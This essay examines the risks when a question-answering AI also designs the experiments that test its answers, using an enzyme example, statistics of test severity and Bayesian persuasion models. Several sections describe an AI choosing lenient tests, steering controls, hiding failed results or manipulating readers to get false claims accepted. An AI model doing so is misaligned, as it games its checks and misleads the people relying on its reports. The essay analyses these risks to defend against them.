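# Risks when an AI that answers a question also designs the experiments that test its answer

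## What an AI that tests its own answers gets to choose

An oracle AI does nothing except answer questions in text, and people decide what to do with the answers. AI safety researchers have discussed such systems for nearly two decades as a way to use a very capable machine without letting it act. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on a forum that has hosted much of this discussion, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Pablo's entry of the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum also credits him, but only with an "apparently". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, noted in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that someone proposed the idea every now and then, usually adding that a machine that only answered questions would need no goals. He disagreed, because a system has to search to find the right answer among all possible replies, and searching includes deciding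 what information to get.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the first long treatment of oracles in *Thinking inside the box*, defining an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They concluded that oracles are probably safer than AI systems free to act. That exception matters because people act on the answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) mentions authors who still want to build AI as a kind of oracle, and repeats the 2012 warning that isolating a system guarantees little if its aims differ from those of its users.

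Some of an oracle's answers are easy to check. If the answer is a pair of factors of a large number, the user can multiply them. But an oracle is most useful on questions where people cannot judge the answer by looking at it, and *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists answers that are hard to verify among the dangers of the oracle approach. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) raises the possibility of a friendly oracle that suggests only moves whose value the player is smart enough to understand. Such an oracle would be easier to trust, but it would also withhold any good move the player could not understand.

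Experiments seem to offer a way to test an AI's answer without following the reasoning behind it, since how a material behaves in a furnace does not depend on how well anyone argued beforehand. It is therefore natural to pair a question-answering AI with a laboratory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed version of this idea, a "Scientist AI" that explains data and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. It assigns probabilities to several competing theories and proposes experiments likely to tell them apart. People carry out the experiments, the new data go back into the system, and the cycle repeats. The AI thus picks the experiments and also works out what the results mean for its theories.

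### The choices inside a test

Suppose a company makes an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and wants a version that can withstand hot water. Most enzymes lose their shape and stop working when heated. The company asks an AI, which replies that a certain mutation, a swap of one of the protein's building blocks for another, makes the enzyme survive heat better than the original. The company's chemists can't tell from the sequence whether this is true, so they ask the AI how to test it. In this example, the AI is the answerer and its statement about the mutation is the claim.

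Suppose the claim is false, and the parent and the mutant both keep 40% of their activity after ten minutes at 60 °C. Whoever designs the test makes at least six decisions, in roughly this order, and any of them can allow the false claim to pass.

1. Which experiment to run: if the chemists measure how fast each enzyme works in a hot tube, a mutant that is faster at every temperature wins, even though heat destroys it just as quickly.
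2. Which control to use, the control being the comparison case, alike in everything except the mutation: if the parent enzyme comes from a batch that has sat in a freezer for a year, the mutant looks tougher because it is fresher.
3. Which success criterion to set, meaning the measured outcome and the threshold that decide whether the claim has passed: "keeps at least 30% of its activity" is a mark that the parent would also reach.
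4. Which analysis to apply: a rule that discards tubes with unusually low readings as pipetting errors can remove the very mutant samples that the heat destroyed.
5. Which results to report: out of runs at six temperatures, the write-up may contain only the one where the mutant happened to come out ahead.
6. Who judges the outcome: a second copy of the answerer, with the same mistaken idea of how the mutation works, may read the report and find it convincing.

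All of this can happen even if every reading in the report is genuine, and a chemist who repeated the work exactly as written might well get the same result. This makes the problem different from fraud and harder to catch by checking the data, the usual remedy.

### What a pass is worth

Some elementary statistics shows how much a bad choice costs. The prior probability of a claim is how likely it is before the test, and the posterior probability is how likely it is once the result is in. The false-pass rate is the probability that a test is passed although the claim is false. (Its complement, the chance that the test would have exposed a false claim, is roughly what philosophers of science mean by severity.) Bayes' rule connects them:

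posterior after a pass = (prior × chance that a true claim passes) ÷ (prior × chance that a true claim passes + (1 − prior) × false-pass rate)

Suppose 30% of the answerer's claims about mutations are true, and the test passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 240 of the 300 true ones and 35 of the 700 false ones pass, so a claim that passes has a 240/275, or about 87%, probability of being true. If using the old freezer batch as the control raises the false-pass rate to 50%, 350 false claims pass alongside the 240 true ones, and the probability drops to 41%. At a false-pass rate of 80%, it is 30%, the same as before the test, so the company learns nothing from the result. Chemists who don't know about the batch will still believe the probability is 87%.

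Laboratories often base the success criterion on a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if there were no effect. The usual threshold of 0.05 gives a false-pass rate of 5% only if "no effect" in the calculation means the same thing as "the claim is false", and only if the designer fixed a single analysis in advance. A test that uses the old batch as control fails the first condition. The two sets of tubes really do differ, so the p-value may correctly be 0.001, but the difference comes from storage and has nothing to do with the mutation. As more tubes are added, the p-value tends to shrink, the result looks more solid, and the probability that the false claim passes climbs towards 100%.

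### Why the design might be bad

An answerer could have different reasons for proposing the old batch as a control. It may lack skill and overlook that enzymes decay in storage. It may have picked up a bias in training towards answers that please the user or tests that come out positive. Or it may be steering, which means it picks the control so that the false claim will pass, because a pass would serve some aim it has. The protocol is the same in all three cases, so the chemists can't tell them apart by reading it.

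There is decent evidence that bias is separate from lack of skill, and that language models have the bias. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason gave people in 1960. The player sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule and guesses the rule. The player then proposes another three numbers, learns whether they obey the rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 turns in this version. Each proposed triple either fits the player's current guess or contradicts it. Someone who sees 2-4-6, guesses "even numbers" and then tries only triples like 8-10-12 will keep getting yes and never find out that the rule is "any increasing numbers".

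Under the plain instructions, all eleven models proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that contradicted it. Greater ability did not remove this tendency. When Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, wrote out its reasoning before each move, it found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, but its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Prompts that encouraged counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% across the six models that reason in writing.

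The study is a limited guide to laboratory work. Guessing number rules is very different from designing a heat assay, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Jhaveri and colleagues also acknowledge that a test that fits the guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower than the guess, though their rules were mostly broad. The results don't show where the habit of lopsided testing comes from. But these models gained nothing from a wrong guess, so a hidden motive isn't needed to explain it.

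Training could easily give the AI something like a motive to choose lenient tests. If a developer rewards it each time an experiment confirms one of its answers, a false answer with a lenient test earns the same reward as a true answer, and a lenient test is often easier to find than a true answer. Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, in which an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable. Neither problem requires the AI to intend a deception, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

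The reasons to take deliberate steering seriously come more from argument than from measurement. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue that most oracles would have a reason to word their answers to manipulate readers, because this would give the oracle more power over outside events. This assumes an oracle with goals beyond the question it is asked, which Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid building. Even they say that designers must guard against an AI that tampers with the sources of its evidence when it plans real experiments. A proposed experiment gives an AI an unusually good way to influence events if people have agreed beforehand to carry it out.

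The effect of some remedies depends heavily on which of the three causes is at work: lack of skill, a learned bias or deliberate steering. Lessons in experimental design would help an unskilled AI but would make one that steers more effective. The counterexample prompts target a learned bias, but they don't work reliably. One of them, which asked for a rule and its opposite together, cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 10% when the model answered without written reasoning. Changing what training rewards addresses a learned bias but not a lack of skill. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle", which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it, removes a reason to manipulate but would not make an unskilled AI better at designing experiments.

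Other remedies take a choice away from the answerer, so they work even if nobody knows why it would have chosen badly. For example, the chemists can pick the parent batch themselves. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, suggests something similar for whole answers. People would ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time, then exhaustively check a random sample of the answers, say a thousand. They would choose the sample only after the oracle had replied, because an oracle that could deduce which questions were tests might answer those differently.

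That scheme depends heavily on the quality of the checks. If a thousand randomly chosen answers all pass a perfect check, the users can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. If the check misses a fraction *f* of the wrong answers, the bound becomes 0.3% ÷ (1 − *f*). A check that misses half of them doubles the bound to 0.6%, one that misses 95% raises it to 6%, and one that misses them all gives no bound. So random selection is of little use if the answerer also designs the check. The scheme also does not apply directly to the enzyme, since the chemists asked the AI a question that they could not solve.

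### The case for letting the answerer design the test

The best reason to let the AI design the test is that people may be unable to design a good one, while the AI may know better than anyone where its answer is weakest. If the AI chose a mutation based on a subtle feature of how the protein folds, the conditions under which its claim fails may depend on that same feature. A chemist who has never heard of that feature will test the wrong conditions.

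Bengio and colleagues want the AI to favour experiments with high information gain, the amount by which the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. If two theories, that the mutation helps and that it does not, each have a probability of one half, there is one bit of uncertainty. If 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones pass a heat test with a fresh control, that test is expected to remove about 0.48 bits. With the old batch, half of the false claims pass, so the same test is expected to remove only about 0.07 bits. An AI that calculated this properly would reject the old batch on its own, and it could compare far more candidate experiments than a person could.

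The proposal's weak point is that the probabilities come from the AI's own beliefs. The AI learns to estimate information gain from simulated cases. In each one, it draws a theory from its beliefs, imagines the experiment, and draws an outcome from its predictions. If those beliefs contain nothing about decay in the freezer, it will estimate an information gain of 0.48 bits for both versions of the test. The same flaw in its beliefs can then cause both an error in the answer and a blind spot in the test, and calculation inside the system won't reveal it. A steering answerer raises a different worry, because it could use its knowledge of where a claim is weakest to avoid testing it there.

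The AI's superior knowledge gives the chemists a good reason to ask it which conditions would be most likely to disprove its claim. They have much less reason to let it choose the batch of parent enzyme, decide which tubes to throw out or write the report, because a competent chemist can do those things without understanding how the mutation works.

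## Experiments that a false answer would also pass

A poorly chosen experiment can ruin a test even if the chemists do everything after that properly. The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately used the theory to explain the case, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that it was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. Popper had noticed that the theory could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it just as well as a man who gives his life trying to save the child. No behaviour could have counted against the theory, so another case that fitted it was almost no evidence that it was true.

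Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would bend. Astronomers photographed stars near the sun during the eclipse of 1919, and finding no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people unaware of the theory would have expected to fail. He admitted in a footnote that his example was slightly oversimplified, because about half of Einstein's effect also follows from classical physics if light behaves like a stream of projectiles. Checking only whether starlight bends would therefore have been a poor test, because the older physics could have passed it too. Astronomers had to measure the size of the shift to distinguish the two theories.

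### Severity

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives Popper's idea a statistical form with two requirements. The claim must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that it would have agreed less well if it were false. That probability is the severity with which the claim has passed. Mayo explicitly denies that a sincere search for flaws is enough, so an AI that honestly tries to test its answer can still fail to test it severely if it picks a weak experiment.

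In her worked example, a hundred readings of the temperature of a body of water average 152 °F, with a standard error (the typical error of such an average) of one degree. If the true temperature were 150 or lower, at least 98% of such samples would have given a lower average, so the claim "above 150" passes with a severity of about 0.98. With the same readings, the severity is 0.84 for "above 151" and only 0.16 for "above 153". If a test showed that the mutant slightly outperforms its parent, the enzyme company could easily treat that result as support for the stronger claim that the mutant survives an industrial wash, and order production.

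### What a pass adds

Bayesian statisticians, who treat probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises, usually measure the strength of a test by its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, and it multiplies the odds on the claim:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose again that 30% of the answerer's claims are true, so the odds that any one claim is true are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The chemists can choose between a weak test and a strong one. A true claim passes either test 95% of the time, but a false claim is far more likely to pass the weak one than the strong one.

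| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that pass | 80% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.19 | 19 |
| Probability of the claim after a pass | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Probability of the claim after a failure | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Expected information gain | 0.03 bits | 0.62 bits |

Passing the weak test barely changes the probability that a claim is true, because most claims pass. A failure would be quite informative, but only about 15% of claims fail. On average, the weak test yields about a twentieth as much information as the strong one.

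Repeating the weak test helps less than one might expect. If ten weak tests are independent, and a false claim has a 20% chance of failing each one, ten passes raise the probability that the claim is true to about 0.70. It takes 18 such passes to match one pass in the strong test. If all ten tests share a flaw, such as the same stale batch of parent enzyme, the first result may determine the other nine. In that case, the probability is still 0.34 after ten passes.

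These probabilities depend on the assumed prior of 30%. With a prior of 10%, passing the strong test raises the probability to only 0.68. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, objects to this kind of formula because nobody can compute the prior in practice, and because it treats the chance of detecting a true effect as the same whether the effect is large or small. Both objections are fair and are good reasons not to take 0.89 literally. But the comparison between the two tests still holds, since a likelihood ratio of 19 is stronger evidence than one of 1.19 whatever the prior.

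### Where severity and likelihood ratios disagree

For a test with a fixed pass mark, severity and the likelihood ratio often rank designs in the same order, but not always. Suppose true claims pass only 10% of the time and false ones 5%. The test is severe, because 95% of false claims would fail it, but the likelihood ratio is only 2, so a pass raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.30 to just 0.46. Mayo would not regard this as a defect, since severity is meant to measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. But a company deciding whether to build a production line also needs to know the probability.

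van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue that Bayesians can have severity too, if they look for it in how specific a prediction is. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another that it will rain on the third, fourth and seventh. There are 4,060 ways to pick three days out of thirty, and only one of them fits the second theory, so its success would be much more impressive. Specific predictions of this kind raise the amount of evidence that an experiment can be expected to produce.

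That is a judgement about the experiment before anyone runs it. Once the result is in, the Bayesian measure depends only on the result and the hypotheses under comparison, whereas Mayo also considers what would have happened if the result had been different. In her example, a drug trial finds no benefit, and the researcher then searches the patient subgroups until one seems to do well. The likelihood ratio for that subgroup can be large, but Mayo gives it no weight if such a search would usually turn up a promising subgroup even if the drug did nothing. Pre-registration, a dated public record of the plan, matters on her account because it shows whether there was room for such a search.

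The two camps also disagree about what a claim should be tested against, and they argue about it using the same example. Suppose the claim is that 90% of swans are white, and someone sees one white swan. Against the rival claim that all swans are black, the likelihood ratio is infinite. Against "30% are white" it is 3, and against "80% are white" it is about 1.1. Van Dongen and colleagues take this to mean that nobody can say how stringent a test is without naming an alternative. Mayo worries that a claim can look strong merely because its rival was weak, and she wants the test to rule out the other ways the claim could be false. Both points seem largely right. Together they suggest that an answerer should not be the only one to name the rival to its own claim, because it might well choose one as weak as "all swans are black".

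### What "the claim is false" means

The main objection to severity is that it depends on the probability that a false claim would pass the test, and this probability often has no definite value. The claim that the mutation protects the enzyme would be false if the mutation did nothing or if it did harm, and in either case the parent batch could be fresh or stale. Each combination gives the false claim a different chance of passing.

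Mayo had criticised Bayesians for needing a "catchall" hypothesis that covers every rival to a claim, including those nobody has thought of. In *Error and Inference*, a review of the book of that name edited by Mayo and Aris Spanos, the statistician Christian Robert (2011) replied that her own criterion has the same need, because it requires a probability model for the data when the claim is false. He also pointed out that some cases where a claim is true are usually almost identical to cases where it is false. For example, a mutant with 0.1% more activity than its parent looks almost exactly like one with 0.1% less, and no realistic experiment will reliably pass the first and fail the second.

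Mayo replies that the denial of a claim is well defined inside a statistical model. In the water example, the denial of "above 150" is "150 or below", and the worst case is exactly 150, so she does the calculation for that value. The model's assumptions need separate checks. Because she grades severity by the size of the effect, she can say that the readings support "above 151" fairly well and "above 153" poorly. This partly answers Robert's point about claims that touch. Large theories have to be tested a piece at a time. After the eclipse of 1919, physicists still had to rule out a series of explanations that would have saved Newton's theory, many of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction. A precise estimate of the bending of light came only with radio astronomy in the 1960s.

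Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, finds the probabilistic definition of severity elusive and tries to avoid the problem by counting possibilities instead. If the chemists compare mutant and parent ten times, there are 1,024 possible patterns of wins and losses. The claim that the mutant wins every time allows one of them and rules out the other 1,023, so it is very surprising by Dale's measure. This reflects Popper's idea that a good theory rules out a lot, and it needs no model of what happens when the claim is false. But a stale parent batch would also make the mutant win all ten times, and the number of patterns ruled out would be the same.

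Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, object that significance tests can show only that data and a hypothesis are incompatible, not that the data support the hypothesis. Their method gives each hypothesis two numbers, one for how compatible it is with the data and one for how much the data positively support it. The distinction is useful, but the method still starts from a statistical model of the data. If the model leaves out a factor that affected the data, both numbers will be wrong.

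Mayo's reply is the most practical of these, although it shifts much of the difficulty to the checks on the model. Those checks can matter more than the test. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the parent batch is stale, and that 80% of false claims pass if it is, compared with 5% if it isn't. The overall false-pass rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%, and after a pass, the probability that the claim is true is 0.67, not 0.89. The chemists can calculate this only if somebody has considered that storage in the freezer might have affected the batch.

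### How an honest answerer picks weak tests

An AI could pick a weak test for its answer on purpose, but it can also do so by following a reasonable habit. In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha described a "positive test strategy", checking cases where one's hypothesis predicts that something will happen. Players in Peter Wason's number game use this strategy when they guess that the rule is "even numbers" and then try 8-10-12.

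Positive tests, which try cases that a rule says will work, are more useful than Wason's game suggests. Klayman and Ha found that they are usually the better choice when the thing being sought is rare. Suppose 1% of all possible mutations protect an enzyme from heat. The AI's rule also picks out 1% of mutations, and half of its picks are right. If the chemists test a mutation that the rule recommends, they have a 50% chance of finding an error in the rule. The chance falls to about 0.5% if they test one that it rejects, because the protective mutations it missed are mixed in with thousands of useless ones.

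Experiments that only try cases where the hypothesis predicts success can't reveal that it is narrower than the truth. Suppose the AI claims that a mutation protects an enzyme from heat only if it adds a salt bridge (an attraction between two oppositely charged parts of the protein) in a particular loop, when in fact any mutation that stiffens the loop works. The AI proposes twenty more mutations that add salt bridges, and all twenty enzymes survive the heat, so the claim looks well supported. Only a mutation that stiffens the loop without adding a salt bridge could expose the mistake, but the AI has no reason to propose one because it expects that enzyme to fall apart.

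Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models number games with mostly broad rules, and positive tests do worst when the rule is broad. Their results are good evidence that the models favor positive tests, but this habit probably does less harm in a search for something rare, such as a heat-proof enzyme.

### Information gain and the missing explanation

An AI could avoid the positive test strategy by ranking experiments by their expected information gain, as the Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues would. This works well in the salt bridge example if the AI's theories include "anything that stiffens the loop". That theory and the salt bridge theory make opposite predictions about a stiff loop without a salt bridge, so testing such a loop gets a high score.

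Choosing experiments by expected information gain works badly when the right explanation is missing from the theories being compared. Suppose the AI has two theories, that a mutation helps an enzyme withstand heat and that it does not, and neither involves storage. Both predict no difference between the parent enzyme from the freezer and a fresh sample of it. No result could favour one theory over the other, so the expected gain from comparing the samples is zero. Yet this cheap comparison would reveal the flaw in the heat test.

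If the AI gave even a 1% probability to the theory that storage weakens the enzyme, and the comparison could settle whether it does, the expected gain would be 0.08 bits, more than from the weak test in the table. At 10% it would be 0.47 bits. Machete quotes the statistician Sprott's remark that a hypothesis nobody has thought of necessarily has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Setting aside 5% for "something else" doesn't help much, because information gain depends on what each theory predicts and "something else" makes no specific prediction.

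Even an AI that knows about freezers will score the comparison at zero if it counts only information about the claim itself, because two samples of the parent give no information about the mutant. The benefit appears only in the next experiment, so the AI would have to plan at least two steps ahead to see it.

Bengio and colleagues propose a design with one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that answers questions. Both carry an explicit measure of uncertainty to guard against overconfident predictions. The theory generator is the right kind of remedy, but something has to prompt it to look for a new theory. Data from a stale parent batch wouldn't, because they fit "the mutation helps" very well. If the AI mistakes the weak test for the strong one and wrongly treats ten passes as independent, it will put the probability that its answer is false below one in a trillion,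 when the correct probability may still be 0.34.

This is a problem for any Bayesian reasoner, not just the Scientist AI. A chemist who has never had trouble with a freezer will make the same mistake. But the chemist has colleagues with other experience, and it makes sense to ask them for explanations the AI has left out before the AI ranks the experiments.

### Software tests that the code already passes

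In software, a test can end up unable to expose an error. Suppose an online shop means to give a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but a bug in its code limits the discount to orders above 100. The shop uses an AI tool that generates many candidate tests, runs each one on the existing code, keeps those that pass and deletes the rest, including any that correctly expect a discount at exactly 100 euros.

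Suppose a tool generates tests for a program and deletes any that fail. The program should give a discount on an order of exactly 100 euros, but a bug prevents it. A test that expects the discount fails, so the tool deletes it. A test that expects no discount passes, so the tool keeps it. The finished set of tests may run every line of the program without a failure, but it would do so whether or not the code was correct. The pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a severity of zero, which means it is no evidence that the code is correct.

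One sensible reason to build a tool this way is that programmers often want to know whether a change has accidentally altered what a program does, and tests that match the old behaviour are good at detecting that. But they don't test whether the code is correct, so when somebody fixes the discount, the tool's test will fail and make the repair look like a mistake. If the same AI wrote both the code and the tests, a clean report mostly shows that its tests are consistent with its code. The shop would do better to take the expected results from its written discount policy and have a person look at the failed candidates before anyone deletes them.

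*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes an algorithm that St George's Medical School trained on its past admissions decisions. The algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities. If the school had checked it against those same decisions, it could have scored well, because the decisions contained the same bias.

Coston's remedy is to name one specific way the algorithm could be wrong, and then build a test that would probably catch that error. To pass, the algorithm must predict legitimate outcomes, such as an applicant's later grades, better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. In her admissions example, the algorithm passed this test for gender but not for race. She treats the failure as inconclusive because a sound algorithm can also fail the test, and she warns that even a pass leaves other kinds of error unchecked.

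## How honest results can mislead when an interested party picks the experiment

Someone who wants a claim accepted has a reason to choose a weak test, but not one so weak that nobody would believe a pass. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how weak a test such a person would choose. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants to convince a judge.

The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, but neither knows whether this one is. The prosecutor chooses the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge sees what he chose, and he must by law report everything he finds.

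The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 defendants out of 100 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can double that number with an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is guilty with a probability of one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty. Nobody has deceived her, and she knows both that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions and how often it flags the innocent.

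Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's possible beliefs after the result, weighted by their probabilities, average out to her belief before it. Here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. He gains nothing if she still has some suspicion when she acquits, so he makes sure she acquits only innocent defendants. He also gains nothing if she is more than 50% sure of guilt when she convicts, so he makes her exactly 50% sure.

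### How weak the test will be

The same reasoning works for any claim. Let *p* be the probability of the claim before the test and *t* the probability that the receiver demands before accepting it, with *p* below *t*. Suppose true claims pass with probability *a* and false ones with probability *f*. The receiver accepts a claim that passes if

p·a ÷ (p·a + (1 − p)·f) ≥ t

Solving for *f* gives the highest false-pass rate that she will tolerate, a·p(1 − t) ÷ (t(1 − p)). At that rate, the share of all claims that she accepts is p·a + (1 − p)·f = a·p ÷ t. This is largest when every true claim passes, so *a* = 1 and

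false-pass rate = p(1 − t) ÷ (t(1 − p))

share accepted = p ÷ t

Here the answerer has the prosecutor's role and the enzyme company has the judge's. Suppose 300 of the answerer's 1,000 claims about mutations are true, and it picks whichever test gets the most claims accepted.

| | Company demands 50% | Company demands 70% | Company demands 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that pass | 43% | 18% | 5% |
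| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 2.3 | 5.4 | 21 |
| Claims accepted | 600 | 429 | 333 |
| False claims among them | 300 | 129 | 33 |
| Expected information gain | 0.28 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.72 bits |

All 300 true claims pass whether the company demands 50% or 90%. Demanding 90% cuts the number of false claims it accepts from 300 to 33. The company doesn't need to know how to design a better test, because the answerer has to design one to get any claims accepted.

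In this model, the company may not benefit from the evidence. If the judge acquitted all 100 defendants without any investigation, she would be right 70 times. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly acquits 40 and correctly convicts 30, so she is still right 70 times. The investigation doesn't improve her accuracy because the prosecutor has left her at the point where convicting and acquitting are equally good. A perfect investigation would have made her right all 100 times.

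A strict threshold doesn't change this if it is just the receiver's break-even point. Suppose a failed production line costs the company nine times what a working one earns, so it needs 90% confidence to break even. The company accepts 300 true claims and 33 false ones, and its gains and losses almost cancel out.

The receiver benefits only by demanding stronger evidence than she needs. If the judge, who breaks even at a 50% probability of guilt, announced that she would convict only at 90%, about 97 of every 100 verdicts would be correct. She would find this hard to stick to, because if the prosecutor brings her a case with a 60% probability of guilt, convicting is then the better choice. If he expects her to give in, he will ignore the announcement.

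### Tuning the test and hiding the failures

The prosecutor can choose any false-pass rate. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption by saying that "the truth" can mean whatever the best available investigation would show, so he only needs to be able to make that investigation less informative. But laboratories often can't adjust their tests so finely. Suppose the chemists will use either a fresh parent batch or the old one from the freezer. On the earlier figures, a pass makes a claim 87% probable with the fresh batch but only 41% with the old one. A company that requires 50% would reject every claim tested with the old batch, so even an answerer that only wants acceptance will choose the fresh one. It would prefer a batch stored for a few months, but the chemists don't offer one. A short list of permitted experiments can therefore protect the company, provided that none of them makes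 a passing claim only slightly more probable than the company requires.

The prosecutor also needs to know what the judge believes. If she thinks that 25% of defendants are guilty, not 30%, she gives a flagged defendant only a 44% probability of guilt and acquits everybody. The prosecutor may be more careful if he is unsure of her threshold. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to require a 50% or a 90% probability of guilt. If he designs the test for 50%, he gets 60% of defendants convicted if she requires 50% and none if she requires 90%, an average of 30%. If he designs it for 90%, he gets 33% convicted in either case. So a receiver may get a better test by not revealing her threshold.

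The most fragile assumption seems to be that the prosecutor runs one public investigation and reports what he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this realistic for drug trials, which companies must register before they enrol patients. But an answerer that can run simulations or control laboratory equipment might do many experiments that nobody else sees. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) let the sender experiment in private and show the receiver only the results that suit her, as long as she doesn't fake any. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments she ran.

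In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer wants to be 75% confident that it is good. If the seller can run only one public test, she chooses one that lets one in three bad products pass. If she can instead run tests secretly, ten on average with the exact number left to chance, she repeats a stricter test and shows the buyer a pass if she gets one. Every good product passes this test, but only one in 21 bad products does. Over all the attempts, one in three bad products still gets a pass. A buyer who knows how the seller works is therefore still 75% confident that a product with a pass is good, while a buyer who thinks she ran only one test is 95% confident.

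Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender can do as well experimenting in private as in public if she can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a response bad enough for her to deter other strategies. They show that one such stable outcome exists, but people may not settle on it. They also cite related models in which a sender without commitment does worse. Still, the result undercuts the popular remedy of making the sender publish every result. If she can design the experiment freely, this requirement doesn't help a receiver who already allows for hidden results. It does protect receivers who don't, and they are probably the majority.

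### A designer who knows more than the judge

The prosecutor knows no more about the defendant than the judge does, but an answerer might know much more about its claim than the chemists do. Jiang's *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) studies a sender who has a private hint about the truth and then picks a public experiment. The receiver can learn from the choice of experiment as well as from its result. Earlier work that Jiang summarises found that, if experiments cost nothing, a sender with a favourable hint often prefers a more revealing experiment, so proposing a weak one suggests that the sender has doubts.

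The cost of each result can determine whether confident senders choose tougher tests than doubtful ones. A drug company must pay to treat trial patients who don't recover, so bad news costs it more than good news. Jiang finds that in such cases confident senders still choose tougher tests. For a start-up that pays its engineers a bonus for each feature that works, good news costs more. If good news is expensive enough, a thorough test costs a confident sender the most, because she expects the most good news. Confident and doubtful senders may then choose the same test, and the receiver can learn less than she would from a sender with no private information.

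A heat test costs about the same whether or not the mutant survives, so if the AI knew of a stronger test that was just as cheap and proposed a weak one, the chemists should lower their confidence in the claim. This doesn't follow if the AI didn't think of the stronger test.

Unlike the sender in Jiang's model, the researchers in *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) can use a hint to rig the result. A drug has even odds of working in Milan and, independently, in Copenhagen, and a regulator cares about its average effect across the two cities. The researcher treats one patient in one city. Without the drug, the patient's health score would be 0 or 1 with even odds, and a working drug adds 1. A researcher who picks the city blindly gets a score of 2 in a quarter of trials. After seeing a 2, the regulator should expect an average effect of 0.75.

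Suppose the researcher secretly learns whether the drug works in one of the cities, and runs the trial there only if it does. Now 37.5% of trials score 2, but the regulator should then estimate only 0.67. If she needs at least 0.6 to approve the drug, she still approves after a 2, but the trial is worth a third less to her. If she needs 0.7, she never approves, and the researcher would be better off if he could prove that he had picked the city at random.

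Di Tillio and colleagues find that manipulation doesn't always hurt the regulator. If the researcher gives the drug to a patient who would have scored 1 anyway, a 2 means the drug works in that city and a 1 means it doesn't. A demanding regulator can gain from this because luck no longer affects the result, but only if she understands what the researcher is doing. She loses if he runs several trials and reports the best. They cite a real case of selective sampling, 111 trials of an energy-saving programme in the United States. The early trials tended to take place where the effect was large, and the effect was smaller at later sites. Even with over eight million people in the trials, the average effect for the country was hard to estimate.

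All these regulators and judges correct perfectly for the motives of whoever supplies their evidence. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* describes a laboratory test of a model like that of Di Tillio and colleagues, with people playing both researchers and evaluators. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, which suggests that the evaluators didn't discount the evidence enough.

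### Rules for the receiver

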